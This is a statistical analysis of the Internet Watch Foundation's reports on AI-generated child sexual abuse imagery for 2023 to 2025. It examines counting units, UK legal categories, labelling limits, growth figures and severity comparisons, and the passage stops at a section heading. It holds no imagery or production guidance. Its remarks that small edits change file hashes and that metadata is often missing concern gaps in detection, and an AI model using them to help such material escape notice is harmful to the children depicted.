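# AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery in the Internet Watch Foundation's annual reports, 2023 to 2025

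## How the IWF hotline counts, grades and labels material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online, assesses it against UK criminal law and works with technology companies to remove it. CSAM means images and videos that are criminal because they show the sexual abuse of a child. Since early 2023 the IWF's hotline has also monitored CSAM made with generative AI, and the charity's annual reports are among the few regular counts of this material. The IWF (2024) launched its report for 2023 in London on 23 April 2024. The Oman Observer (2025) covered the report for 2024 on 23 April 2025. The report for 2025 came out in late April 2026, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

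### Where reports come from

The hotline counts each entry in its log as a report. Most entries are web addresses suspected of hosting CSAM. Members of the public send them through the IWF's website or one of more than 50 reporting portals around the world. In *Reports analysis*, part of the 2023 report, the IWF sorts its outside sources into the public, police, member companies, other hotlines and "other". Children can also report imagery of themselves through Report Remove in the UK and Meri Trustline in India. They may send a file that has no known web address.

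The IWF's own staff are the largest source of reports. The charity is one of the few hotlines in the world with legal authority to search for CSAM as well as receive complaints about it. Its searches produced 287,273 reports in 2025, or 64% of all those the hotline assessed (IWF, 2026, executive summary). What the hotline finds therefore depends heavily on where analysts choose to look.

Many reports turn out not to involve criminal material. Of the 132,710 reports the public made in 2023, 34% correctly identified CSAM, a figure that includes repeat reports of the same address. The IWF therefore keeps one total for reports assessed and a smaller one for reports "actioned", where an analyst confirmed that the entry contained, linked to or advertised CSAM and then acted on it. Some actioned reports are of adverts or links that display no imagery, which are illegal in themselves but may have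 no severity grade.

### One page, forty files

The grades come from the Sentencing Council's guideline on sexual offences. Category A covers images involving penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, or sadism. Category B covers images involving non-penetrative sexual activity, and Category C covers all other indecent images.

The hotline applies these grades in two separate workstreams, and the results can look very different. In a hypothetical case, a member of the public reports a web page that displays 40 different files (35 single images, two collages and three videos). One of the videos is Category A, and the other 39 files are Category C.

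An analyst opens the page, confirms that it is criminal and logs one report, entering the age band of the youngest child and the most severe category visible anywhere on the page. The IWF explains in *Methodology and datasets*, from the 2024 report, that those two entries may relate to different images. The invented page goes into the log as a single Category A report.

A second team, the image classification assessors, then grades the files one at a time. For a single image, the assessor records the most severe category and the age and sex of every child. For a collage or a video, the assessor records the most severe category but no details of individual children. The IWF sets this limit partly for speed and partly to protect staff from repeated viewing. An hour-long video and a clip of a few seconds therefore each receive one grade, although the longer video has more footage that could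 reach Category A.

Once the assessor has finished, the IWF's grading software creates a hash for each file, a short string of letters and numbers that identifies that exact file. The page now has 40 graded items and 40 hashes. The IWF counts the whole page as Category A in its statistics on reports, but only one of the 40 items as Category A in its statistics on imagery. Both figures are correct, but comparing a percentage of reports with a percentage of files is misleading.

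AI-generated material is processed in the same way. If three of the 40 files are AI-generated and the analyst notices, the page adds one to the number of reports containing AI imagery and three to the number of AI files. A page of 40 files is fairly realistic, since the 245 actioned reports with AI imagery in 2024 led to more than 7,600 files, about 31 per report.

Hashes affect the counts too. If the same 40 files appear at a second address, the hotline can log a second report, but assessors don't need to grade the files again. Changing a single pixel gives a file a new hash, so two versions that look identical to a person count as two items. The IWF notes in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, from the 2025 report, that some creators of AI imagery generate large sets of images depicting the same child. A count of files is therefore a poor guide to the number of children depicted.

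Besides files from web reports, assessors grade material from the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds imagery that UK police forces and the National Crime Agency have collected. According to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, they assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the database in 2025, and a significant proportion did not meet the criminal threshold. When the IWF compares AI files with non-AI files, the non-AI group may therefore include police material that did not come from a web report.

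### Two legal routes for AI-generated imagery

UK law has no separate category for AI-generated CSAM. What matters is whether an image looks like a photograph.

Section 1 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* makes it an offence to take or make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. Section 7 of the same Act defines a pseudo-photograph as an image, made by computer graphics or in any other way, "which appears to be a photograph". Section 160 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1988* covers possession. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, advises its lawyers in *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* to ask whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. The CPS says AI-generated images can pass this test, and the method of creation makes no difference to the offence.

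The IWF calls such imagery realistic. Its staff grade it A, B or C, the same way they grade a camera image. They add the web address to the IWF URL List, which internet providers use to block pages. They add the file's hash to the IWF Hash List, which platforms use to stop known files at upload. They also work to have the material removed.

Imagery that does not look photographic, such as a cartoon, a drawing or obvious computer graphics, falls under section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*. According to the Act's official notes, such an image is "prohibited" if it is pornographic, is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and has content that matches a list in the section. An image counts as pornographic if one would reasonably assume it was produced solely or mainly for sexual arousal. The child may be imaginary. Section 65 excludes indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs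 from the definition, so the same image cannot fall under both offences.

These conditions are harder to meet than the test for a photograph, which is whether the image is indecent. An AI image that would be Category C if it looked photographic might not be criminal if it looked like a drawing. As AI images become more realistic, the number of criminal images can therefore rise even if people generate no more images, because more of them fall under the broader offence.

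Pages with prohibited imagery go on a separate Non-Photographic Imagery (NPI) URL List, described in the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*. This list has a much narrower reach. The UK is one of the few countries that criminalise non-photographic material, and the list covers pages hosted elsewhere. When a page is hosted in the UK, the IWF sends the hosting company a notice and the company removes it. At the end of 2024 the list held 380 addresses, and 38 of the IWF's 206 members subscribed to it, according to the IWF's *Non-photographic child sexual abuse*. Severity percentages for AI imagery cover only realistic imagery, because Categories A to C belong to the law on indecent photographs.

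### How a file comes to be labelled AI-generated

Analysts can confirm and grade a realistic file without knowing whether AI was involved, because the offence is the same either way. They add the AI label separately, and only when they have grounds to.

According to *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, from the IWF's 2024 report, analysts record imagery as AI-generated only if its source or metadata (the information stored with a file) suggests this. The IWF acknowledges that even trained analysts may be unable to tell the most convincing AI imagery from real images. It expects that staff will increasingly assess AI imagery as real without knowing it, and warns that they could already have seen more AI imagery than they have recorded.

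In March 2026, a month before the 2025 annual report, the IWF repeated both the rule and the warning in *Harm without limits* (2026), a study of AI-generated CSAM. In the foreword, the IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, adds that staff can often recognise some AI imagery only because they know the victim and know that the event in the image never happened.

*‘Infinite violations’*, Desmarais's Euronews article on the study, gives looser criteria. Desmarais writes that the IWF's researchers apply the label if the imagery contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is AI, or if the creator has given any information about the use of AI. The creator's information fits easily under "source", but obvious mistakes do not, and on this point the IWF's own wording is the better guide to its data. Analysts might use visual faults informally, as a reason to look harder at where a file came from.

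Visual faults are becoming less useful for identifying AI-generated material. The IWF reports that its analysts no longer find irregularities in generated content apart from minor blurring, although complex videos with several people still show defects. An analyst writing in the 2025 report says the overly polished look that staff used to mention when asked how they spotted AI is no longer a dependable sign in still images, since many now look ordinary, grainy or badly lit. Metadata can also be missing by the time a file reaches the hotline.

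For these reasons, the errors are mainly AI-generated files that the hotline does not recognise as AI. The hotline could also label a real photograph as AI-generated if somebody described it that way, but the IWF's warnings concern missed AI files, which should become more common as realism improves. Assessors still grade and hash a missed file, but they count it as non-AI imagery. The reported AI share is therefore too low, and the non-AI group that the IWF uses for comparison contains an unknown number of AI files, probably the most convincing ones.

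If analysts recognise a shrinking fraction of AI files each year, recorded growth will be slower than real growth, and the recorded number could fall while the real number rises. A large recorded increase is harder to attribute to the labelling rule, unless sources have become more open about their use of AI. The IWF has published no estimate of how many AI files its analysts fail to recognise, so nobody can correct the figures for these omissions.

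### What changed between the three reports

The IWF's figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 do not form a fully consistent series. The 2023 report's table of AI material, headed *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, counted web addresses. It included a column for 228 addresses where analysts had tagged AI-generated content that was not CSAM. The 2024 table dropped that column and gave its figures in reports, a slightly wider unit than web addresses. Alongside it, the IWF published a count of individual AI files.

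That addition was part of a larger reorganisation. For the 2024 report the IWF marked every statistic with one of six tags, listed in *Key notes*: reports, URLs, images, videos, images and videos together, and "Multichild", for data on each child in an image. It also cut back its figures on "self-generated" imagery, in which a child appears with no perpetrator physically present. Analysts mark a web address as containing such imagery if they see even one instance, and by 2024 they were marking 91% of addresses, up from 27% in the second half of 2018. At that level the marker did little to distinguish one address from another. The count of reports containing AI imagery works similarly and could eventually have the same problem, which is a good reason to prefer the file counts where they exist.

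For 2025 the IWF divided its data again, into reports, URLs, images, videos, children and hashes. It also changed the basis of its headline figure. The 2024 report highlighted all 245 actioned AI reports, realistic and prohibited together, whereas the increase announced for 2025 covers only reports of realistic imagery, which rose from 193 to 491.

From October 2025, assessors had a new "exploitative" category for images that sexualise or victimise a child, or are linked to known exploitation, but cannot be graded as criminal. Sometimes this is because staff cannot confirm the person's age. In just over two months they placed more than 72,000 images in the category, including some they had previously assessed as lawful. The category is separate from Categories A to C and does not add to the count of criminal imagery.

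An outside academic, Dr Jeffrey DeMarco, reviewed the 2024 and 2025 reports. The IWF called him a "critical friend" for the 2024 report, and he wrote that he had worked with the team to make sure the commentary accurately reflected the data. In the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*, the IWF thanks him for his review and approval. His involvement gives some assurance about how the charity presents its numbers, but that is different from having outsiders regrade a sample of files. An internal quality assurance team of five checks the grading itself, and the IWF places that team under a different director from the rest of the hotline.

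Even when carefully checked, the hotline's records are not a survey of the internet, because the IWF largely cannot see files that people keep on their own devices or exchange over encrypted networks. The IWF acknowledges in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its total for AI videos depends partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. It excludes its separate snapshot study of a dark web forum from the annual report counts. In its executive summary for 2025, the IWF warns that the findings reflect its operational work and "should not be interpreted as a measure of global prevalence".

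## Reports containing AI-generated imagery and their share of all reports

In 2025 the IWF hotline logged 491 reports with realistic AI-generated CSAM, up from 193 in 2024 and nearly twelve times the 42 logged in 2023. These were still only about one in every 635 reports that analysts confirmed that year.

| Hotline count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI imagery | 42 | 193 | 491 |
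| Reports with prohibited AI imagery | 9 | 52 | not given |
| All AI reports | 51 | 245 | not given |
| Web addresses with other AI content | 228 | not given | not given |
| All confirmed reports | 275,652 | 291,273 | 311,610 |
| All assessed reports | 392,665 | 424,047 | 451,210 |
| Realistic AI reports as a share of confirmed reports | 0.015% | 0.07% | 0.16% |

The figure of nine prohibited reports for 2023 is 51 minus 42, and the percentages in the last row are calculated from the rows above. The overall totals for 2024 and 2025 come from the IWF's *Reports assessment* and *Types of Reports*.

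The 228 addresses in the 2023 column do not belong in calculations of growth because their AI content was not CSAM. The IWF listed 212 of them under child sexual abuse imagery and 16 under prohibited imagery, so the pages were probably criminal because of other material and also had some AI content. Adding the 228 to the 51 AI reports would give 279 and make it look as if AI material became rarer in 2024.

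### Increases of 380%, 154% and 400%

The IWF's headline increases of 380% for 2024 and 154% for 2025 are not comparable because the first covers all AI reports and the second covers only realistic ones. For realistic reports alone, the increases were about 360% in 2024 and 154% in 2025. Percentage growth slowed, although the number of realistic reports rose by more in 2025 (298) than in 2024 (151).

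The older measure, which the IWF used for 2024, cannot be calculated exactly for 2025 because the IWF gives no number of prohibited AI reports for that year. It does report 82 prohibited AI files. If these were all the prohibited AI files the hotline found, and each was on its own page with no realistic imagery, there would have been 573 AI reports in 2025, 134% more than in 2024. With no prohibited reports, the increase would have been 100%. The older measure would therefore have given a smaller headline figure for 2025, probably between 100% and 134%.

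There is still good reason to prefer the realistic series. The IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From* lists 311,610 confirmed reports for 2025 separately from 439 reports of prohibited imagery, whether AI-generated or not. Dividing all AI reports by the confirmed total would mix the two groups.

The Japan Times carried a third figure, an increase of 400% in the first half of 2025. The IWF had recorded 210 web pages with AI-generated material in those six months, against 42 in the same months of 2024. (The number 42 is also the count of realistic reports for the whole of 2023, but this is a coincidence.)

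Subtracting the half-year counts from the annual counts shows roughly when the growth happened. This gives between 151 and 203 reports for the second half of 2024, depending on whether the 42 pages included prohibited imagery. The first half of 2025 had 210, only 3% to 39% more, so most of the 400% increase had happened by the end of 2024. The second half of 2025 had at least 281.

These numbers are so small that one discovery can change a year's result. If an analyst had found one site with 50 pages of AI imagery in 2024 and logged each page, that site would have accounted for a quarter of the year's reports of realistic AI imagery. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

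### What the share measures

Confirmed reports are the right denominator because many assessed reports turned out not to be criminal. Reports containing realistic AI-generated imagery made up 0.16% of confirmed reports in 2025, but would be 0.11% of assessed reports.

The 2023 confirmed total counts web addresses, whereas the 2024 and 2025 totals count reports, which include some files that children sent in directly and, in 2025, a few newsgroups. Web addresses made up 290,637 of the 291,273 confirmed reports in 2024 and 310,437 of the 311,610 in 2025. Using only the web addresses as the totals leaves the AI shares at 0.07% in 2024 and 0.16% in 2025.

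A bigger problem is that reports can cover very different amounts of material. An IWF analyst writes that the largest volume of proactive work comes from image hosting services, which often put each image at its own address. A thousand photographs stored that way can produce a thousand reports, while a single page with a thousand AI images produces one. The share of reports therefore reflects how often analysts find pages with AI imagery, but it is a poor guide to how much AI imagery they find. The IWF's figure for still images in 2025 is higher, at about 1%.

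AI is also far more prominent in prohibited imagery than in realistic imagery. In 2024, the hotline identified 460 web addresses with non-photographic imagery and logged 52 reports with prohibited AI imagery. The second figure is about 11% of the first, compared with 0.07% for realistic imagery. The IWF's figures don't show whether the proportion rose or fell in 2025.

### Did AI videos "fuel record levels"?

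On 16 January 2026, three months before its annual report, the IWF said in a press statement that "extreme" AI videos "fuel record levels" of the material its analysts find. The record was for confirmed reports, which the IWF put at 312,030 for 2025, up 7% from 291,730 (*AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 2026).

AI-generated imagery accounted for very little of that increase. According to the annual reports' totals, the hotline confirmed 20,337 more reports in 2025 than in 2024, and realistic AI reports account for 298 of them, or about 1.5%. Without realistic AI reports in either year, the total would still have risen by 7%, from 291,080 to a record 311,119.

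The claim is about AI videos, and the IWF does not say how many of the 491 reports contained them. Even if all 491 did and none of the 2024 reports did, AI videos would account for 2.4% of the increase.

Nearly all of the increase came from the hotline's own searches. Analysts confirmed 287,152 proactive reports in 2025. In 2024 they assessed 267,788, so they confirmed at most that many. Proactive searching therefore supplied at least 19,364 of the 20,337 extra reports, or 95%. There could have been more material to find, or analysts could have searched more efficiently or spent more time on sites where each image has its own address. The totals alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

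Reports containing AI imagery would have had to rise by about 10,170, or 34 times the recorded rise, to account for even half of the 20,337 extra reports. Some of the extra reports may have contained AI files that nobody labelled, but the IWF has published nothing to suggest errors on that scale.

Elsewhere in the statement, the IWF says that AI material is "contributing" to the record, which is true, but only just. The stronger wording suggests that AI caused the record, and the hotline's report counts do not support that. The statement also gives figures for individual video files, where AI material grew much more steeply, but the record total is a different measure.

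The January totals do not match the annual reports. The total for 2025 fell from 312,030 in January to 311,610 by April, a difference of 420. The January total for 2024 was 457 higher than the 291,273 in the 2024 report. The January totals probably included prohibited imagery, because the differences are close to the 439 prohibited reports in 2025 and the 460 non-photographic addresses in 2024. But the numbers do not match exactly, and the IWF gives no explanation. The test above has the same result with the January totals, with AI accounting for about 1.5% of the increase.

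### The IWF's case for concern

On its web page for *Harm without limits*, the IWF writes that the proportion of AI material "remains comparatively small" among everything its analysts act on, and that the volume and severity of AI imagery have increased "exponentially". Three annual report counts are too few to establish exponential growth, and the rate of increase in reports fell between the second year and the third.

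Most of the IWF's case for concern does not depend on AI's share of reports. People make this imagery from photographs of real children, including children whose abuse is already on record, so new material can appear of a victim long after the abuse ended. The IWF says the harm to those children can be as "profound and enduring" as the harm from other child sexual abuse material. The 311,000 other reports the hotline confirmed in the same year do not lessen that harm.

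The IWF also argues that people with little technical knowledge can now produce such imagery quickly and in large amounts. This argument is about the future, and the small current share is less reassuring about that. If reports of realistic AI imagery kept growing by 154% a year and the confirmed total by 7%, AI imagery would pass 1% of confirmed reports in 2028. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since two annual increases are a weak basis for predicting growth.

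Some evidence from outside the hotline, which doesn't depend on analysts recognising AI files, also points to growth. Vicky Young runs Stop It Now, a British helpline for people worried about their own sexual behaviour towards children. In the IWF's January statement, Young says the number of people telling the helpline about their own use of AI to view or create CSAM doubled in a year. Of those who said they had accessed AI-generated images, 91% had also seen images of real children made without AI. People who contact a helpline are not typical of offenders, and publicity about AI may have made them more likely to mention it.

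### Children who believe imagery of them is fake

Report Remove, the UK reporting service for children, provides a separate set of figures. Since 2025, children using it have been able to say whether they think the imagery of themselves is fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives the results up to the end of June 2026.

In 2025, 397 Report Remove reports included at least some imagery that the child believed somebody had faked, followed by 420 in the first six months of 2026. Analysts confirmed that 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports contained criminal imagery. The 221 reports make up about 19% of the 1,175 Report Remove reports that the hotline actioned in 2025, so suspected fakes are far more common in Report Remove than AI imagery is in the hotline's records overall.

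These counts are based on what children believe. "Faked" covers ordinary photo editing and computer graphics as well as AI, and an analyst's confirmation means only that the imagery is criminal. A child may well know better than an analyst whether an image is faked, though, because the child knows whether the original photograph was ever taken. Part of the increase in 2026 could come from a longer period of use or from more children noticing the question, since the option was new in 2025 and the IWF does not say in which month it began.

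The IWF does not say whether any of the 221 confirmed reports are also among the 491 AI reports for 2025, so adding the two numbers could count some reports twice. Its labelling rule allows analysts to rely on a file's source, which might include the child's own account, but the IWF does not say whether they do so for these reports. If no reports overlapped and every suspected fake were AI-generated, the total for 2025 would be 712, or 0.23% of confirmed reports.

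The figure of 397 also appears in the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) for a different measure, the number of "sextortion" cases, in which somebody threatens to share a child's sexual imagery unless the child pays or sends more.

### The American count

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, now counts more than 400,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* gave a total of 1.5 million, including 1.1 million reports from Amazon about possible CSAM in AI training data. Neither number is comparable with the IWF's 491. The IWF counts only reports in which its own analysts have confirmed criminal AI imagery, whereas NCMEC counts what companies and the public submit, including failed attempts to generate imagery and more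 than 200,000 reports that do not explain how AI was involved.

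## Counts of individual AI-generated images and videos

The IWF's analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated files in 2025, only 14% more than in 2024, although reports containing such files rose by 154%. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while the number of still images fell by about a third.

| AI-generated files | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic images | 7,050 | 4,586 | −35% |
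| Realistic videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| All realistic files | 7,063 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Prohibited files | 581 | 82 | −86% |
| All criminal AI files | 7,644 | 8,111 | +6% |
| Realistic files per realistic report | 37 | 16 | −55% |

The figure of 7,050 is 7,063 minus the 13 videos, assuming that all 13 were realistic. The table has no 2023 column because that year's annual report counted only web addresses. The IWF counted AI files in 2023 in a separate study of one dark web forum.

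### The forum study

According to the IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023), analysts examined 11,108 AI images that users had shared in September 2023 on a forum for child sexual abuse material, which had sections for AI imagery. They confirmed 2,978 as criminal, of which 2,562 were realistic. According to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*, users posted 20,254 AI images there that month, and the 11,108 were the ones the IWF considered potentially criminal.

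The IWF sensibly kept these results out of its annual figures. The hotline's AI reports from April 2023 to March 2024 came almost entirely from the open web, according to the IWF's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'* (2024). Using 2,562 as the missing count for 2023 would give a 176% rise to 2024, but this would compare one month on a single forum with a year of reports from many sites.

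The IWF studied the same forum again between 9 March and 7 April 2024 and published the results that July in its *AI CSAM Report Update*. Users had posted 13,906 AI images, fewer than in the first study, but analysts found more criminal images. Of the 3,512 criminal images, 2,985 were realistic and 527 were prohibited images. Analysts also found nine videos, having found none in the first study.

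The two counts behind the 18% rise in criminal images are not fully comparable. Analysts examined only a selection of images in 2023 but every image in 2024, so the 2024 count may include some that a selection would have missed. The IWF also warns that a few regular creators supplied large batches of the images. If one of them had stopped posting in February 2024, the 2024 count could have been much lower even if nothing else had changed.

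The forum results also suggest how incomplete the annual counts are. The 2,985 realistic images from those 30 days equal 42% of the realistic files the hotline counted in all of 2024. Of the 12,148 different images in the second study, 86% had no useful metadata. On the forum, analysts could identify an image as AI-generated by where users had posted it. If somebody reposted the same image on an ordinary website, analysts would often have neither that clue nor useful metadata, and they would record it as non-AI under the IWF's labelling rule.

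### Three trends from the same files

In March 2026 the IWF reported "record levels" of AI imagery and a 14% increase in "criminal AI content" (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The 14% figure covers only realistic files. The increase was 6% when prohibited files, which are also criminal, are included.

Some of the 14% rise could come from creators switching from cartoon-like images to photographic ones. Prohibited files fell by 499 between the two years while realistic files rose by 966, so switching could explain at most about half of the rise.

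The 260-fold rise in videos is correct, but it depends heavily on the small 2024 count of 13. If analysts had found 50 videos that year, the rise would have been 69-fold. The 2025 total of 3,443 videos is better evidence of a large change. The Japan Times (2025) reported two AI videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025, which leaves 11 of the annual total for the second half of 2024 and 2,157 for the second half of 2025. The sudden jump therefore came in the first half of 2025, and the count grew by a further 68% in the second half.

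The fall in still images is easy to miss because the IWF usually gives either the combined total or the number of videos. Reports of realistic AI imagery averaged about 37 still images each in 2024, and about nine still images plus seven videos in 2025. Analysts found AI material on more pages, but with fewer files on each.

The number of still images fell by 2,464. The IWF's *Imagery assessment* notes that a single web address can hold thousands of images, so one very large collection in 2024, with nothing like it in 2025, could account for the whole fall.

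The published file totals also contain small inconsistencies. The IWF says it assessed 15,036 AI images and videos over the two years, which is 56 fewer than the sum of 7,063 and 8,029, and it does not explain the difference. In January 2026 it reported 3,440 videos for 2025, but it later gave the count as 3,443. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the trends.

### Near-identical files

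The second forum study counted 13,906 posted images, or 12,148 (13% fewer) after removing exact copies. It still counted images that differed only slightly as separate images, as the hotline does when it counts by hash.

This can make AI imagery look more plentiful relative to non-AI imagery. Suppose one person copies a photograph to 200 websites without changing the file, and another generates and posts 200 slightly different versions of one scene. Both have put 200 images online, but the copied photograph adds one to the file count because every copy has the same hash, while the generated images add 200.

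The contrast is less sharp in practice. People often crop or resize photographs, which gives them new hashes, and an assessor writes in the IWF's *Severity of Images* that many non-AI images are stills from a single video. The IWF also found that 180 of the 4,586 AI images in 2025 were grids of several smaller images, and it counted each grid as one image. The annual reports do not group similar files, so it is unclear how many separate sets the 4,586 images came from. If a few people created most of them, changes in those people's activity could sharply raise or lower the count.

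### AI's share of criminal files

AI-generated files made up 1% of the 449,298 criminal images that the IWF recorded in 2025. They made up 5.4% of the 63,682 videos, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. For images and videos combined, the AI-generated share was 1.6%, about ten times AI's share of confirmed reports.

The IWF published two totals for 2024, which complicates comparison with 2025. The front page of its 2024 report gives 729,696 criminal files, while its *Hotline assessment overview* gives 734,048, described as all criminal hashes. The larger total is 4,352 higher and includes more than 4,000 prohibited files, which the smaller total probably leaves out. The matching total for 2025 would be 512,980, the sum of the criminal images and videos above.

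| Realistic AI files as a share of | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal images | about 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Criminal videos | about 0.03% | 5.4% |
| Criminal images and videos together | about 1.0% | 1.6% |

The IWF gives the number of criminal videos in 2024 only as more than 47,000, so the separate shares for that year are approximate.

Most of the rise in the combined share comes from the smaller total, which fell by 30%. The 8,029 AI files from 2025 would have been 1.1% of the 729,696 criminal files from 2024. The IWF attributes changes in what it sees partly to which police data its staff review. The IWF's *All-time hash data* shows that 317,101 of the criminal files assessed in 2025 were new. Staff had already hashed the other 197,730 and were checking them or adding detail. The IWF gives no such split for 2024, so the two totals may not cover the same kinds of work.

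The police files and repeat checks also make AI's share look smaller than its share of newly found material. The IWF traces all 8,029 AI files to its 491 reports, whereas the overall total includes files from the police database. If every AI file was new, AI accounted for about 2.5% of new criminal files in 2025, which is a better estimate of its share of what the hotline was adding to its records.

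AI contributed noticeably to the rise in criminal videos. The IWF's *Analysis of Video Severity* puts that rise at 50%, which implies about 42,500 videos in 2024. The earlier figure of more than 47,000 implies a rise of about 35% at most. The 3,430 additional AI videos account for between a sixth and just over a fifth of the increase, depending on which figure is right. AI contributed far less to the rise in confirmed reports. The IWF also says staff reviewed more video than before, which alone would have raised the video count.

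### Did creators switch from images to videos?

The IWF gives several reasons for the rise in AI videos, including where its analysts searched and what the public reported. The hotline logs the source of every report, so it could check these two reasons, but its page on AI material does not break down the AI files by source. The IWF also says that many more video models became available in 2025, which "may" have contributed. The timing fits the half-year figures but does not show how much of the rise the new models caused.

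The last reason is that people may have moved from making still images to making videos, which would explain both the fall in images and the rise in videos. The IWF says of this shift, "This is not something we record", but its analysts say they have seen it. They look at this material every day, so they are well placed to notice such a change. However, they see only the sites they search and the pages people report, and a change in either could look like a change in what creators do.

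The hotline's other figures give little support to the idea that creators switched from still images to videos. If they had, AI's share of criminal images should have fallen, but it stayed at about 1% because the total number of criminal images also fell by roughly a third. This isn't conclusive, since police data could explain the overall fall while something else caused the fall in AI images.

The figures for 2026 are harder to reconcile with a lasting switch from images to video. In October the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI images in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the numbers as 6,310 and 4,512. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says the new figures cover only still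 images and that video is also growing noticeably. Creators may well have started making videos while continuing to make images. The low image count in 2025 could then reflect where analysts looked, or it could seem low because a few large collections raised the 2024 count.

Using 2025 as the baseline also makes the recent growth look steeper. The 6,310 images from the first half of 2026 are 40% more than the total for all of 2025, but 10% fewer than the 7,050 from 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 12,600, or 79% above 2024.

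The 4,512 images now given for 2025 are 74 fewer than the 4,586 in the annual report. The annual report's figure would make the increase 38% instead of 40%.

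## Severity of AI-generated imagery compared with non-AI imagery

In 2025, IWF assessors graded 65% of AI-generated videos as Category A, the most severe of the three legal grades, compared with 43% of non-AI videos. For images, the figures were 23% for AI-generated and 15% for non-AI. The evidence that AI material is becoming more severe over time is much weaker, as Category A made up 39% of realistic AI files in 2024 and about 41% in 2025.

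The IWF's AI page for 2023 gives the number of reports but no severity breakdown. For 2024, the IWF graded AI images and videos as one group and placed 39% in Category A. That share is consistent with a count the IWF (2025) published a year later, of 2,621 Category A items by the end of October 2024. Those items alone are 37% of the year's 7,063 realistic files. For 2025, the IWF separated images from videos and compared each with non-AI files.

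| Severity in 2025 | AI videos | Non-AI videos | AI images | Non-AI images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 65% | 43% | 23% | 15% |
| Category B | 30% | not given | 13% | 35% |
| Category C | 5% | not given | 64% | 50% |

The Category B shares for images, and the Category C share for AI videos, are what remains after subtracting the published figures.

A larger share of AI images than of non-AI images was in Category A, the most severe grade, and in Category C, the least severe. A much smaller share was in Category B. The IWF draws attention to the higher Category A share, but Categories A and B together made up 36% of AI images, compared with 50% of non-AI images. Among AI videos, 95% were in Category A or B.

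### The 2025 report's second set of percentages

The IWF's overview of AI material in the same report gives different figures. It lists 65% of AI videos as Category A, compared with 46% of "non-AI images", and 33% of AI images, compared with 23% of "non-AI videos". These percentages appear to cover 2024 and 2025 together, and the words "images" and "videos" seem to be swapped in the two non-AI figures.

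The 23% cannot be for videos. In 2025, 43% of non-AI videos, or about 25,900, were Category A, and those alone make up at least 24% of all non-AI videos from 2024 and 2025 combined. With the labels switched back, the comparisons are 65% against 46% for videos and 33% against 23% for images.

The 33% is also what the annual figures produce when pooled. Taking 39% of the 7,050 AI images from 2024 and 23% of the 4,586 from 2025 gives about 3,800 Category A images out of 11,636, or 32.7%. (The 39% includes 13 videos, too few to matter.)

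The share among AI images fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, which the pooled figure of 33% does not show. The pooled figure is closer to the 2024 share because the hotline counted more AI images that year, so it overstates the share for 2025. Comparing it with the 15% for non-AI images in 2025 would give a gap of 18 points, when the real gap that year was 8 points.

### How much of the gap comes from video

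In 2025, about 41% of all AI files and 18% of all non-AI files were Category A. These shares are calculated from the IWF's rounded percentages, and the IWF did not publish them itself.

The AI figure adds the 2,233 Category A videos in the IWF's January 2026 statement to 23% of the 4,586 AI images, which gives about 3,290 Category A files out of 8,029. Subtracting AI files from the year's totals leaves 60,239 non-AI videos and 444,712 non-AI images. At Category A rates of 43% for these videos and 15% for these images, about 92,600 of the 504,951 non-AI files are Category A.

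Part of the 23-point gap has nothing to do with how severe AI material is within each format. Videos reach Category A more often than images whether or not they are AI-generated, and they made up 43% of AI files but only 12% of non-AI files. If AI videos and images had been exactly as severe as non-AI ones, 27% of AI files would still have been Category A:

(43% × 43%) + (57% × 15%) = 27%

Format therefore explains about 9 of the 23 points, and the other 14 come from higher severity within each format.

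Applying the AI rates to the non-AI mix of formats instead gives 28%, so format would explain 13 points and severity within formats about 10. Neither calculation is more correct, but both leave a substantial gap after adjusting for format. Even so, the comparison of 41% with 18% is misleading when quoted alone, because much of the difference reflects how many videos analysts happened to find.

### AI's part in the rise of Category A videos

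AI-generated files made up 1.6% of all criminal files in 2025 but about 3.4% of those in Category A. Among videos, the AI-generated share was 5.4% overall and about 8% in Category A.

AI also contributed far more to the growth in Category A videos than to the growth in confirmed reports. The IWF says Category A videos of all kinds increased by 29% in 2025, and notes that this is the increase as a proportion of the previous year's total for all videos, not growth within the category. That note must be wrong, because the IWF gives increases of 14% for Category B and 214% for Category C on the same basis, and the three figures add up to 257% instead of the overall rise of 50%.

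If the 29% figure means that the number of Category A videos grew by 29%, assessors graded about 6,300 more of them than in 2024. AI videos account for 2,229 of that increase, or around 35%, compared with about 1.5% of the increase in confirmed reports. Excluding AI videos from both years, the number of Category A videos would have risen by about 19%.

### Claims that AI material is becoming more extreme

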